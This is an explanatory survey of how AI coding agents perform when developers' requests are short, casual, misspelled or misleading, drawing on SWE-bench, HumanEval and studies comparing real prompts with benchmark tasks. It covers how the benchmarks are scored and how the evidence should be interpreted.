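# Reliability of AI coding assistants when requests and context are noisy or incomplete

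## What a coding assistant is given and how its output is judged

An AI coding assistant is software that writes, changes or explains code when a developer describes what they want, usually in ordinary language. It generates the code with a code model, a large language model that can write programs. Early assistants mostly completed the line a developer was typing. Many current ones, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, work as coding agents, which read a project's files, run commands and edit code over many steps without the developer dictating each one.

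A coding assistant is reliable if its code consistently does what the developer wanted across requests. Researchers have mostly measured this with clear, complete task descriptions. But developers type short messages, paste partial error logs, forward hastily written customer tickets, or point the assistant at code that is already broken.

AI coding tools now produce a large part of new software. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, agents opened 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Nobody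 has measured the share for the whole industry.

### From message to patch

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of real requests with benchmark tasks, gives "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" as typical of what people send to coding assistants.

The code model never receives the developer's sentence alone. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles its input and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order of the input for OpenAI's agent. The harness supplies general instructions and a list of tools the model may call, such as a command line or a web search. It then adds a description of which folders the agent may change and when it must ask for permission, followed by any standing instructions the developer has saved, and then the current folder. The developer's seven-word sentence comes last.

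The model answers with either a final message or a request to use a tool. For the crash, it might request a search for the code that reads incoming data. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model. The model might then open a file, edit it, and run the project's tests. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool request. By then the input may hold many files and pages of command output, though the developer wrote only one line of it. If the text grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which can also lose details.

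A coding assistant's main output is a patch to existing code, which adds, removes or alters lines in particular files. A project usually has a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and either pass or fail.

The same task looks quite different as an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a feature that a project keeps in its tracker. Kim and colleagues, working from GitHub's default templates, sort the contents of a bug report into five fields. An invented issue for the server crash, with all five filled in, could look like this:

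```
Server exits when a client posts an empty body to /import

Problem: A POST request with an empty body stops the whole
  server process.
Desired behaviour: The server answers with status 400 and the
  message "empty body", and keeps running.
Steps to reproduce: Start the server with default settings, then
  run: curl -X POST http://localhost:8080/import
Environment: version 2.3.1, Python 3.12, Ubuntu 24.04
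Additional information: First seen after the upgrade from 2.2.
```

The short message contains only the problem, so several quite different patches would answer it. The server could reject the request with an error, treat the empty body as an import of zero records and report success, or drop the request silently. Only the line on desired behaviour shows which one is wanted. A request is underspecified when several programs with different behaviour would satisfy it equally well. Most real requests are closer to the short message than to the issue. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, 88% of real prompts gave only a problem, at most with a stray remark, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks.

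### Benchmarks of single functions

Researchers judge generated code by running it. Comparing its text with a reference solution works badly because many different programs do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" introduces HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python problems. The problems were written by hand because the models had trained on a large part of GitHub, which could have included solutions to published exercises. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, and a docstring, which is an English description inside the code. It writes the rest of the function, which is then run against an average of 7.7 tests.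 One docstring asks for the "sum of all of the odd elements that are in even positions" of a list, without saying whether positions count from zero or one. The examples below it, which a hurried request might leave out, show that counting starts at zero, since the answer for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 is 12 (5 plus 7).

The usual score is Pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first answer passes all the tests. Models choose their output partly at random, so one attempt per task gives a shaky estimate. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 answers for each task, counted the number c that passed, and computed

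pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked from the n all fail, so the formula gives the probability that at least one of them works. For k = 1 it reduces to c/n. If 50 of the 200 answers to some task pass, the task contributes 25% to Pass@1 and about 95% to pass@10. The gap was just as wide in practice: Codex, the 2021 model of that name, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one answer and 70.2% with a hundred. A developer who has no tests ready to pick out the winner gets a result much nearer to 28.8%.

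Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, collected a companion set called Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), with 974 tasks from crowdworkers who knew some Python. For each task, a worker supplied a description, usually one sentence, along with a working function and three tests. The instructions asked for descriptions concrete enough that a person could write the code without asking questions. The model's prompt includes all three tests, and the same tests are used to grade its answer.

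Some vague tasks got through anyway, such as one to count the squares in a rectangle. Austin and colleagues therefore removed or rewrote tasks in part of the set by hand, leaving 426 that they judged unambiguous. On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, the same model solved 63% before the edits and 79% after. The edits also fixed odd function signatures and mismatched tests, so the 16-point gain does not measure the effect of ambiguity alone.

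### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Writing one function from a good description is a small part of a developer's work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to test models on whole projects. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had accepted, resolved an issue, and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

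For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the codebase as it stood before the fix, 438,000 lines on average. It does not see the tests used to judge its patch. Some of these tests check the fix, and others, which already passed before the change, check that the patch broke nothing else. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses R for the codebase, X for the agent's patch, and R ∘ X for the codebase with the patch applied. The issue counts as resolved if every test passes on R ∘ X, with no partial credit. The resolution rate is the share of issues resolved, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as successes.

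Issues in the original SWE-bench set came straight from the tracker, and some lacked the information needed to pass the hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one in which a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored one of its arguments and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a deprecation warning in one exact wording, which the project's developers settled on later in a discussion that the agent cannot read.

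To remove SWE-bench tasks with underspecified issues or unfair tests, OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience and had three of them review each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The reviewers rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% once other faults were included. It picked 500 of the remaining tasks and named the set SWE-bench Verified. The resolution rate of GPT-4o, with the best harness tried, rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase came from easier tasks, but the rate also rose among tasks of equal difficulty.

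People have checked that the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified are sufficient, so a high score shows what an agent can do with clean inputs. The best model in the 2023 SWE-bench paper resolved 1.96% of the original tasks; by February 2026 the record on Verified was 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped reporting Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from their training data, and that many of the tasks they still failed had faulty tests. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set drawn from larger projects. The best pass rate on the public part of that set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

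### Partially structured input

A complete issue can still be untidy. One issue in SWE-bench Verified, from the code-checking tool pylint, mixes a sentence of complaint with a short piece of code, a link to a picture, a line on the expected output and a pasted printout of version numbers. Free text combined in this way with machine-formatted pieces such as error traces, logs, configuration or code, in no fixed layout, is partially structured input. Tickets inside companies often look rougher than the pylint issue. An invented one for the server crash:

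```
server down again after the nightly import, think its the empty
file thing?? log:

Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/srv/app/server.py", line 212, in handle
    records = parse(body)
  File "/srv/app/parser.py", line 48, in parse
    header = lines[0].sp

config on that box:
import:
  max_size_mb: 20
  allow_empty: true
  on_error:
```

The trace, Python's list of the function calls that led to the crash, breaks off before its last line, where Python prints the type of error. The configuration stops at a setting with no value. Still, the ticket is more useful to an agent than the seven-word message because it gives a file and a line number. It could also mislead the agent, because the setting `allow_empty: true` suggests that the server should accept empty input, whereas the issue above requires an error.

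### Surface noise, missing information and misleading context

The ticket is imperfect in several ways that need different remedies. We can tell them apart by comparing the programs that would satisfy the developer with the programs that fit a literal reading of everything the model receives.

Surface noise changes a request's wording but not its meaning, so a good model should produce the same patch for "servr crashs on emtpy input, pls fix" as for the correctly spelled sentence. Kim and colleagues isolate this kind of change by rewriting formal issues in a casual style without removing any facts.

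When a request leaves out information, too many different programs can satisfy it literally. "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" fits both a server that returns an error and one that reports success. Rereading the request won't settle which is wanted, so the agent has to find the answer elsewhere or ask. The codebase often contains it. If every other part of the server already answers empty requests with status 400, for example, the input as a whole is complete even though the request is not. OpenAI made the same distinction in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, where it gave the investigating agents access to each project so that they could separate ambiguity that nearby code resolves from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer.

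Misleading context is false, outdated, broken or planted material that, taken literally, rules out what the developer wants. Examples include an old design note about how the server treats empty files, or a bug report for a crash that a colleague fixed last week. When the bug has already been fixed, the agent should leave the code unchanged, and Gloaguen and colleagues built a benchmark from 200 such cases. The agent's best defence is to check what it has read against how the code behaves now. OpenAI's audit also lists misleading prompts separately from underspecified ones.

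Spelling mistakes usually count as surface noise, but some make a request misleading. For example, a developer might ask for a fix to `parse_date` but mean `parse_data`. The mistake is harmless if the project has no `parse_date`, because a search finds nothing and the near match is obvious. If both functions exist, the mistake sends the agent to working code.

The cut-off error trace in the ticket above is missing the line that would have named the error, though an agent can recover it by running the code on an empty file. A cut can also make a log misleading even when every remaining line is true. Python sometimes prints two traces in a row when the code that handles one error runs into another. If the developer pastes only the end of that output, the log contains a complete trace of the later error and nothing about the first. An assistant that takes the log literally would repair the error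 handler and leave the original fault alone.

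## How real requests differ from benchmark prompts

The text of a SWE-bench task is an issue that one developer wrote for other developers. People write differently to an assistant, and Kim and colleagues measured how much the two kinds of text differ and how much this difference lowers assistants' performance.

### What developers type

The real requests in this comparison come from SWE-chat, a public collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents. An agent on SWE-bench gets a single message, so the comparison uses only the first message of each of 5,851 sessions. Of these, 1,589 asked for new code or for debugging. More than half of those were discarded because a person had not typed them. The discarded messages included 542 written by language models, nearly all of them plans from Claude Code's planning mode, and 273 into which software around the agent had inserted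 its own text. That left 718 requests to compare with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, sorted the contents of each text into categories. For a bug fix these are the five fields of the invented server issue. For a feature request there are three: the feature itself, the motivation for it, and additional information. A check by hand found 93% of the model's assignments for the real requests fully appropriate. The shares of texts that contain each field are:

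| Type of request | Field | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fix | Steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fix | Environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fix | Additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature request | Motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature request | Additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Nearly all real requests and benchmark tasks state a problem or name a feature, but they differ in what else they include. Of the real requests, 64% include nothing else, compared with 2.5% of benchmark tasks. Counting texts that add only a link, a date or some other remark raises these shares to the 88% and 7% mentioned earlier.

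A request with little information can still be long. Real requests average 1,427 characters, not far below the 1,672 of the benchmark with the shortest prompts in the comparison. The scheme counts pasted output and error messages as part of the problem, so a developer who pastes a page of log above the words "fix this" has given only a problem. The rough ticket about the nightly import would probably be among the 88% too, because it has a trace and some configuration but no description of what the server should do with an empty file.

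About 87% of real requests are casual and half are commands, whereas 94% of benchmark tasks are formal and 89% consist of statements.

### The same task in several versions

Kim and colleagues kept the benchmark tasks and changed only the requests, because a low score on real requests could just mean that the real tasks are harder. GPT-5.4 first removed leftover GitHub template text, such as headings, and split each description into its fields without altering the wording. It then rewrote the fields the way developers type, as casual, confident commands without "I", but left code, error messages and file paths unchanged. Any combination of fields gives another version of the same task, with the same correct patch and tests.

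The method requires descriptions that contain every field, and 302 did. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment, which Kim and colleagues copied from the container, the sealed copy of an operating system and libraries in which the agent works. After quality checks by a second model, they dropped 22 tasks and kept 381, made up of 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. These are harder than the tasks left out. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 53.9% of them in their original form and 63.0% of the others.

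For the main test, Kim and colleagues picked one version of each task so that the mix matched the real requests. Roughly three quarters contain only the problem, and the rest add other information. One of them begins, "Fix interactive SpanSelector forcing the axes limits to include 0." Seven models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Anthropic and MiniMax attempted every task three times, using a simple harness that only lets them run shell commands. The table shows resolution rates in percent and changes in percentage points. Kim and colleagues computed the changes before rounding.

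| Model | Original text | Realistic request | Change | Change, bug fixes | Change, feature requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
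| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model resolved fewer tasks, with an average fall of 6.4 points, or about an eighth of what each model resolved before. The fall was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. Six of the seven models also cost more per task, by 6.2% on average, and took slightly more steps. The agents apparently searched a little longer for information missing from the request but mostly did not find it.

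The models' ranking also changed, though the evidence for this is thinner. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs 2.5 times as much per task. But the gap between them shifted by only 1.5 points, from MiMo trailing by 1.0 to leading by 0.5, and each model's score varied by about a point between runs. Under a stricter count, where a task is solved only if two of three runs succeed, the gap shifted by 3.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3). Kim and colleagues report that test for only one of the 21 possible pairs of models.

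### Removing one field at a time

Kim and colleagues then used the two DeepSeek and the two MiMo models to find out which part of the change lowers scores, starting with tone. A casual version that kept all the original facts scored the same on average as the formal text on bug fixes and 1.8 points lower on feature requests. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. The intervals for single models are wide, in one case from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6, so the result excludes a large effect of tone but not a small one. The rewriting also added no typing errors, which need separate experiments.

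Next they shortened the bug reports step by step. In the invented server issue, they would first remove the remark that the crash appeared after an upgrade, then the version numbers, and then the `curl` command that triggers the crash. Together these three removals lowered the resolution rate by 1.8 points on average, and no single one lowered it significantly. The report would still state the desired behaviour, which is that the server should answer with status 400 and the message "empty body". Removing this line as well, which leaves only the bare problem, lowered the rate by another 8.0 points on average, with a range from 7.1 to 8.9, and the loss was significant for all four models. The total drop from the original reports was 9.8 points.

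The desired behaviour was the last field removed, which could have exaggerated its effect. To check this, Kim and colleagues added it to five different combinations of the other fields, using the two DeepSeek models. The resolution rate rose by between 6.4 and 10.4 points each time, and seven of the ten gains stayed significant after a correction for multiple tests. The same figures imply that adding reproduction steps to a bare problem changed the two models' resolution rates by only about 0 and 2 points.

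A likely explanation is that an agent with a command line can work out the other fields. For example, it can post an empty body to the server and see the server exit. But it can't find out by running commands whether the developer would prefer an error or an import of zero records, unless the codebase has a similar case to copy.

The result for environment details transfers less easily to real requests. The agent in this experiment already runs in the right environment, and in 101 of the candidate bug reports the environment field described the agent's own container. But a developer's server may crash only on a customer's machine that runs another version of Python. The agent cannot observe that machine, so the version line might be the most useful one in the ticket.

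Some of the 8 points may also reflect strict tests, like the scikit-learn one that accepted only a single exact wording. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain (2026), writing from inside a company that sells a coding assistant, explains that most real requests allow many valid solutions, so a benchmark tends either to reject good ones or to add artificial requirements. SWE-bench Pro adds requirements, in a list that comes with each task and describes the behaviour that the tests check. Kim and colleagues merged that list into the task description before splitting the description up. For bug fixes from Pro, the desired behaviour can therefore include text that someone wrote to match the tests, and losing that text probably hurts more than losing a reporter's own sentence.

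The same merging probably makes the fall for feature requests look too small. A description of a new feature already contains its desired behaviour, so the added requirements would stay in even the shortest version. In every version, the agent also received Pro's notes on function names and inputs, where they existed, which is more detail than most developers write. Removing the motivation for a feature lowered results by 3.4 points on average, but the loss was significant for only one of the four models.

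Including the desired behaviour in a bug report takes fairly little effort, even for a developer in a hurry. "Server crashes on empty input, should return a 400 and keep running" is still one line. On bug fixes, prompts that gave the problem and the desired behaviour scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher, depending on the model, than prompts that gave the problem and additional information. Sometimes, though, the developer has not yet decided what the server should do.

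### From rewritten tasks to daily work

Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are optimistic estimates of what agents achieve with realistic, sparse requests. This conclusion assumes, among other things, that the people in the logs are representative of developers who use these agents. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, describe them as early adopters. These users work on public projects and chose to install a tool that publishes their sessions. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and employees working on private code are largely missing.

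*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a benchmark built from 132 unedited requests that Meta's developers had typed to an internal assistant. Most of the requests rely on things the developer didn't write down, or tell the agent to follow an example elsewhere in the code. They use internal names for tools and refer to earlier changes by number. One begins "the power search filter is not working properly" and asks the agent to make it behave like another file. So professional developers write incomplete requests too, although the missing facts are often somewhere in the company's systems. The study also tested giving the agent notes that developers had written about the codebase. The notes raised the solve rate by 6.4 points with a basic harness but made no improvement with a harness that had better search tools, which suggests that the agent could find the same facts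 on its own.

The filtering of the SWE-chat messages, however, makes requests look sparser than the ones agents receive. Kim and colleagues wanted to know how people write, so they reasonably discarded the 542 messages from language models. But many of these were detailed plans that agents had received. If all 542 contained more than a bare problem, the sparse requests would make up about half of the two groups together, not 88%. Developers who let an assistant draft a plan first may already avoid much of the loss.

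Another assumption is that one message can represent a whole conversation. Sessions in SWE-chat typically have several turns, and a developer who sees the server report success for an empty import can object. Two benchmarks with simulated users test whether such exchanges make up for a short first message.

King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, replaced each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with a short opening query that leaves out the key details. A language model then plays the developer and answers the agent's messages from the full issue. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini resolved 68% when the simulated developer answered and 40% when every reply said the user was unavailable. GPT-5 fell from 58% to 44%, and two smaller open models dropped by 10 and 12 percentage points. Answers therefore make up for much of what a vague opening query leaves out. Human reviewers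 judged the simulated developer free of faults in 97.5% of 120 conversations, but they checked only whether it stuck to the issue and to its goal, not whether it behaved like a real, busy developer.

Results are worse when the requirements arrive bit by bit. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) takes 75 large tasks from three benchmarks and simulates a developer modelled on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, an expert who writes short messages and corrects details. This developer opens with a vague request, looks through the agent's files after each change, and adds requirements one at a time. The original tests still grade the final code. GPT 5.5 resolved 48.0% of the tasks with the full description and 24.7% in conversation, and Opus 4.8 went from 50.7% to 26.7%. Both needed more than three times as many steps in conversation. Sonnet 4.6 dropped only 2.5 points from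 21.3%.

Missing information explains little of this. About a third of the failure labels were technical bugs, and another third were requirements that the agent had received earlier and forgotten. Only about 12% were requirements that the simulated developer never mentioned, which is a fault of the benchmark. When Raghavendra and colleagues had a more cooperative simulated developer provide the requirements on request, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 both reached 29.3%, still about 20 points below their scores with the full text. The two studies are compatible because answers to questions help an agent that lacks a fact, while a long series of corrections on a large task gives it more chances to forget one. Neither study is evidence that the single-message result of Kim and colleagues greatly exaggerates the problem.

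It is less certain that requests rewritten by a model resemble real ones. The rewritten requests are almost exactly as long on average as the real ones, and human judges found their wording more casual and more imperative than the original text. But their content still comes from bug reports that maintainers of popular open-source projects found good enough to act on. The SpanSelector request names the faulty component and the symptom precisely, while the Meta developer with the broken search filter described both less precisely. Removing fields from the first request would not turn it into the second.

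Harvest does not rewrite requests, but Jha and colleagues used only conversations in which one message led to code that the developer accepted, which excluded requests that needed a correction. Even so, the five models they tested solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Harvest has no fuller version of each request for comparison, so these results do not measure how much the wording lowered the scores.

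Other companies have written short requests from the start. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition argues that current models need far less guidance and describes requests a third the length of SWE-bench Pro's. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 change requests with a median of 148 words, for solutions with a median of 471 changed lines. They picked the final tasks because they were difficult for leading models, so a low score would not measure the effect of short requests either.

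These results may not apply to the best models, because Kim and colleagues tested none of the leading systems of the time, such as GPT-5.6 or Opus 5. In their data, stronger models lost more points, and the relative loss stayed between 10% and 16%. If that ratio held, a model that resolves 80% of clean tasks would lose about 11 points. But better models may also be better at guessing what users intend. In one SWE-INTERACT task, agents had to plan an improved import of author records from a brief request. GPT 5.5's plan covered 96 of 100 points on a checklist of the hidden requirements, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's covered 19. GPT 5.5's resolution rate still fell by about half in that benchmark, so good initial guesses did not prevent the drop.

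The evidence for current models is only indirect. Cursor maintains CursorBench, a set of ambiguous tasks from real sessions with its coding assistant, and deliberately keeps the descriptions short. On version 4.1, Gemini 4 Neon had the best score, 65.4%. The next best among other companies' models were Fable 5.2 at 61.3% and Opus 5.5 at 58.1%. Gemini 4 Neon did much better with more computation, scoring 45.5% at its lowest effort setting, for $1.26 a task, and reaching its best score at $10.67 a task. These are a vendor's own tests, and the tasks differ in size and kind from those in SWE-bench. Cursor does not publish scores for the same tasks with complete descriptions, so it is unknown what share of the failures is due to the short descriptions. Repeating the field-removal experiment with a current model would be the obvious way to find out.

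### Benchmark tasks and real work

Real requests differ from benchmark prompts in the kind of work they ask for, as well as in wording. Only 27% of the SWE-chat sessions opened with a request for new code or debugging, and the comparison by Kim and colleagues leaves out the rest. In SWE-bench Verified, 86% of the tasks are bug fixes. In Harvest, the most common categories are refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and feature requests, and no category makes up more than a quarter of the total.

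For *RealisticCodeBench*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for code with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", altered the tasks so that models could not simply recall the answers, and had 13 engineers vote on whether each was realistic. This produced 376 problems, each available in up to five programming languages. GPT-4.1, the best of 12 models, solved 60.65% on average at the first attempt. Some small models that did well on HumanEval did much worse here. CodeGeeX4-9B, for example, scored 82.3% on HumanEval and 54.0% on the Python problems. The tasks reflect real use, but the requests do not, since the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves. The set also contains only the kind of code developers kept, so it misses whatever assistants failed at.

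The mismatch is wider for changes to existing code. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) reviewed more than 150 code benchmarks and found only two, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, that test edits requested in a person's own words. Python makes up more than 90% of the problems in these two benchmarks but 20–30% of real activity with AI assistants. Neither contains TypeScript, the most-used language on GitHub. Work on websites and the servers behind them makes up 46% of real editing, 24% of EDIT-Bench and none of CanItEdit. Both benchmarks also lack edits to documentation and build files.

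EDIT-Bench uses real instructions collected from nearly 500 users of an editor extension, but half of its problems have four tests or fewer. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined the 15 problems that none of 40 models solved and traced 11 of the failures to faults in the benchmark, such as a missing file or a test with an arithmetic error. The tests can also be too lenient. One problem asks for dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training, and the tests count those layers. An assistant that adds them correctly still passes if it also changes the size of the network's filters, which nobody asked for.

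## Typing errors, rewording and repeated runs

A code model is robust to surface noise, such as casual wording or typing errors, if its programs are as correct with the noise as without it. Kim and colleagues made requests more casual but added no typing errors, so they did not test requests like "servr crashs on emtpy input, pls fix".

A model often writes different programs when it receives exactly the same input twice (run-to-run variation), so comparing one answer to the clean sentence with one answer to the misspelled sentence does not measure the effect of the typing error. Suppose a model fixes the server crash in 80% of attempts, however the developer spells the request. One clean and one misspelled attempt will then have different outcomes about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%). In half of those cases, the typing error will seem to have caused the failure.

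### ReCode's worst-case scores

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad test of this kind. It changes the prompts of HumanEval and MBPP in more than 30 ways that should preserve the meaning. Ten of these alter the description, for example with typing errors, random capitals, synonyms, or a translation into German and back. In one task, "at least 4 characters long" became "ar leasy 4 characters long". Other changes affect the function's name, so that `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` or `finf_char_long`. For the rest, the prompt also contains the first half of a correct solution. Some of these changes rewrite that half as equivalent code, for example by replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. Others change only its layout, by adding blank lines or replacing spaces with tabs.

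Five people compared a sample of original prompts with their changed versions. For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five judged the meaning exactly the same. They found the changed prompts less natural, though, scoring them 0.75 on HumanEval against 0.92 for the originals.

ReCode has three measures. Each takes s random versions of every changed prompt, and s was 5 in the study. With one answer per prompt, the definitions are:

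- Robust Pass is the share of tasks for which the answers to all s changed versions pass the tests.
- Robust Drop is the relative loss, (Pass@1 − Robust Pass) / Pass@1.
- Robust Relative is the share of tasks whose result flips in either direction. A task flips from right to wrong if the original prompt succeeds and at least one changed version fails. It flips from wrong to right if the original fails and at least one changed version succeeds.

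In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, each task has one original prompt and five misspelled versions. A model solves 80 tasks with the original prompt. It solves 60 of these with all five misspelled versions too, and fails the other 20 with at least one. Of the 20 tasks it fails with the original prompt, it solves six with at least one misspelled version, including two that it solves with all five.

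```
Pass@1          = 80 / 100         = 80%
Robust Pass     = (60 + 2) / 100   = 62%
Robust Drop     = (80 - 62) / 80   = 22.5%
Robust Relative = (20 + 6) / 100   = 26%
```

When a model gives n answers to each prompt, Wang and colleagues number them and count the numbers i for which the i-th answers to all s versions are correct. If that count is rc, then

Robust Pass@k = 1 − C(n − rc, k) / C(n, k)

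averaged over all tasks, which is the earlier formula for pass@k with rc in place of c. Robust Relative@k adds two terms of the same form, one with the count of right-to-wrong flips and one with the count of wrong-to-right flips.

The best model in the study, a 16-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, solved 30.5% of HumanEval with the original prompts. Its Robust Pass was 12.8% when descriptions were changed and 21.3% when function names were changed. Rewriting half-finished code caused the largest drop. Robust Pass was 15.9%, compared with 54.9% when the same code was left unchanged.

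These models are long out of date, and the scoring is much stricter than it looks. For the 12.8%, a task counts as solved only if the model solves all of its versions, up to 50 across ten kinds of change. A model with an independent 95% chance on each version would solve all 50 only 8% of the time. Real failures cluster on the same tasks, so the effect is weaker than that, but the drop is still weak evidence of how often a single typing error makes a request fail.

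### Average losses since ReCode

To find out which kinds of noise really occur, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) listed 25 types in *NLPerturbator* and surveyed 52 people who had used language models to write code. A majority considered 18 of the types realistic. More than 70% rejected random character replacement, which earlier robustness tests had used, as unrealistic. Chen, Li and colleagues then applied the realistic types to HumanEval and MBPP, and corrected by hand any prompt that came out unnatural.

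Averaged over six open models and all types of noise, Pass@1 fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP. By contrast, scores on the same two benchmarks fell by half or more under ReCode's worst-case measure. Turning the instruction into a question ("Can you write ...") caused the largest drop on MBPP, to an average of 44.2%.

StarCoder, one of the six models, stopped ignoring capitalization after the word "it" appeared twice in a row. But the models' output was partly random, so one pair of answers cannot show that the repeated word caused the failure.

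More recent models still score lower when prompts are noisy. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, added noise at three levels: typing errors on neighbouring keys, synonyms for single words, and a paraphrase of the whole prompt by a large Qwen model. The table gives Pass@1 on HumanEval in percent.

| Model | Clean | Typing errors | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
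|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 97.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 94.5 |

One HumanEval task is worth 0.6 points, so with typing errors GPT-5-Codex went from 160 solved tasks to 148, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 161 to 156. The table has no error ranges. The loss of twelve tasks is probably a real effect, but the single task that Claude lost when the request used synonyms could easily be chance.

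The typing errors were also much denser than those in ordinary messages. By Yang and colleagues' measure, they altered 35% of the content words in HumanEval prompts and about 10% in MBPP prompts. Five of the six open models lost 10 to 19 points on HumanEval but 0.6 to 4.0 points on MBPP. The sixth, Qwen3-235B, lost 15.2 points on MBPP.

Some of the performance loss from synonym swaps may occur because the swaps change the task. Chen, Li and colleagues checked automatic swaps by hand and judged only 21% of those on HumanEval to be natural. One had changed the "odd" in odd numbers to "queer". Yang and colleagues relied on a text-similarity score, which can miss such errors.

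Paraphrasing lowered the four Qwen models' scores on HumanEval by 22 to 25 points. GPT-5-Codex solved as many paraphrased tasks as original ones, so the paraphrased tasks were still solvable. On the other two benchmarks, paraphrasing lowered the Qwen models' scores by at most 8 points. They may have partly memorized the exact text of HumanEval, which has been public since 2021, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

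### Agents in whole projects

Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of style on agents that work in full repositories. This conflicts less with the losses on single functions than it seems to, because their casual rewriting resembles the rewording in the paraphrase column above, where GPT-5-Codex lost nothing and GPT-5 lost 1.3 points. A loss that small could easily go unnoticed in their data. The larger losses on single functions come from typing errors.

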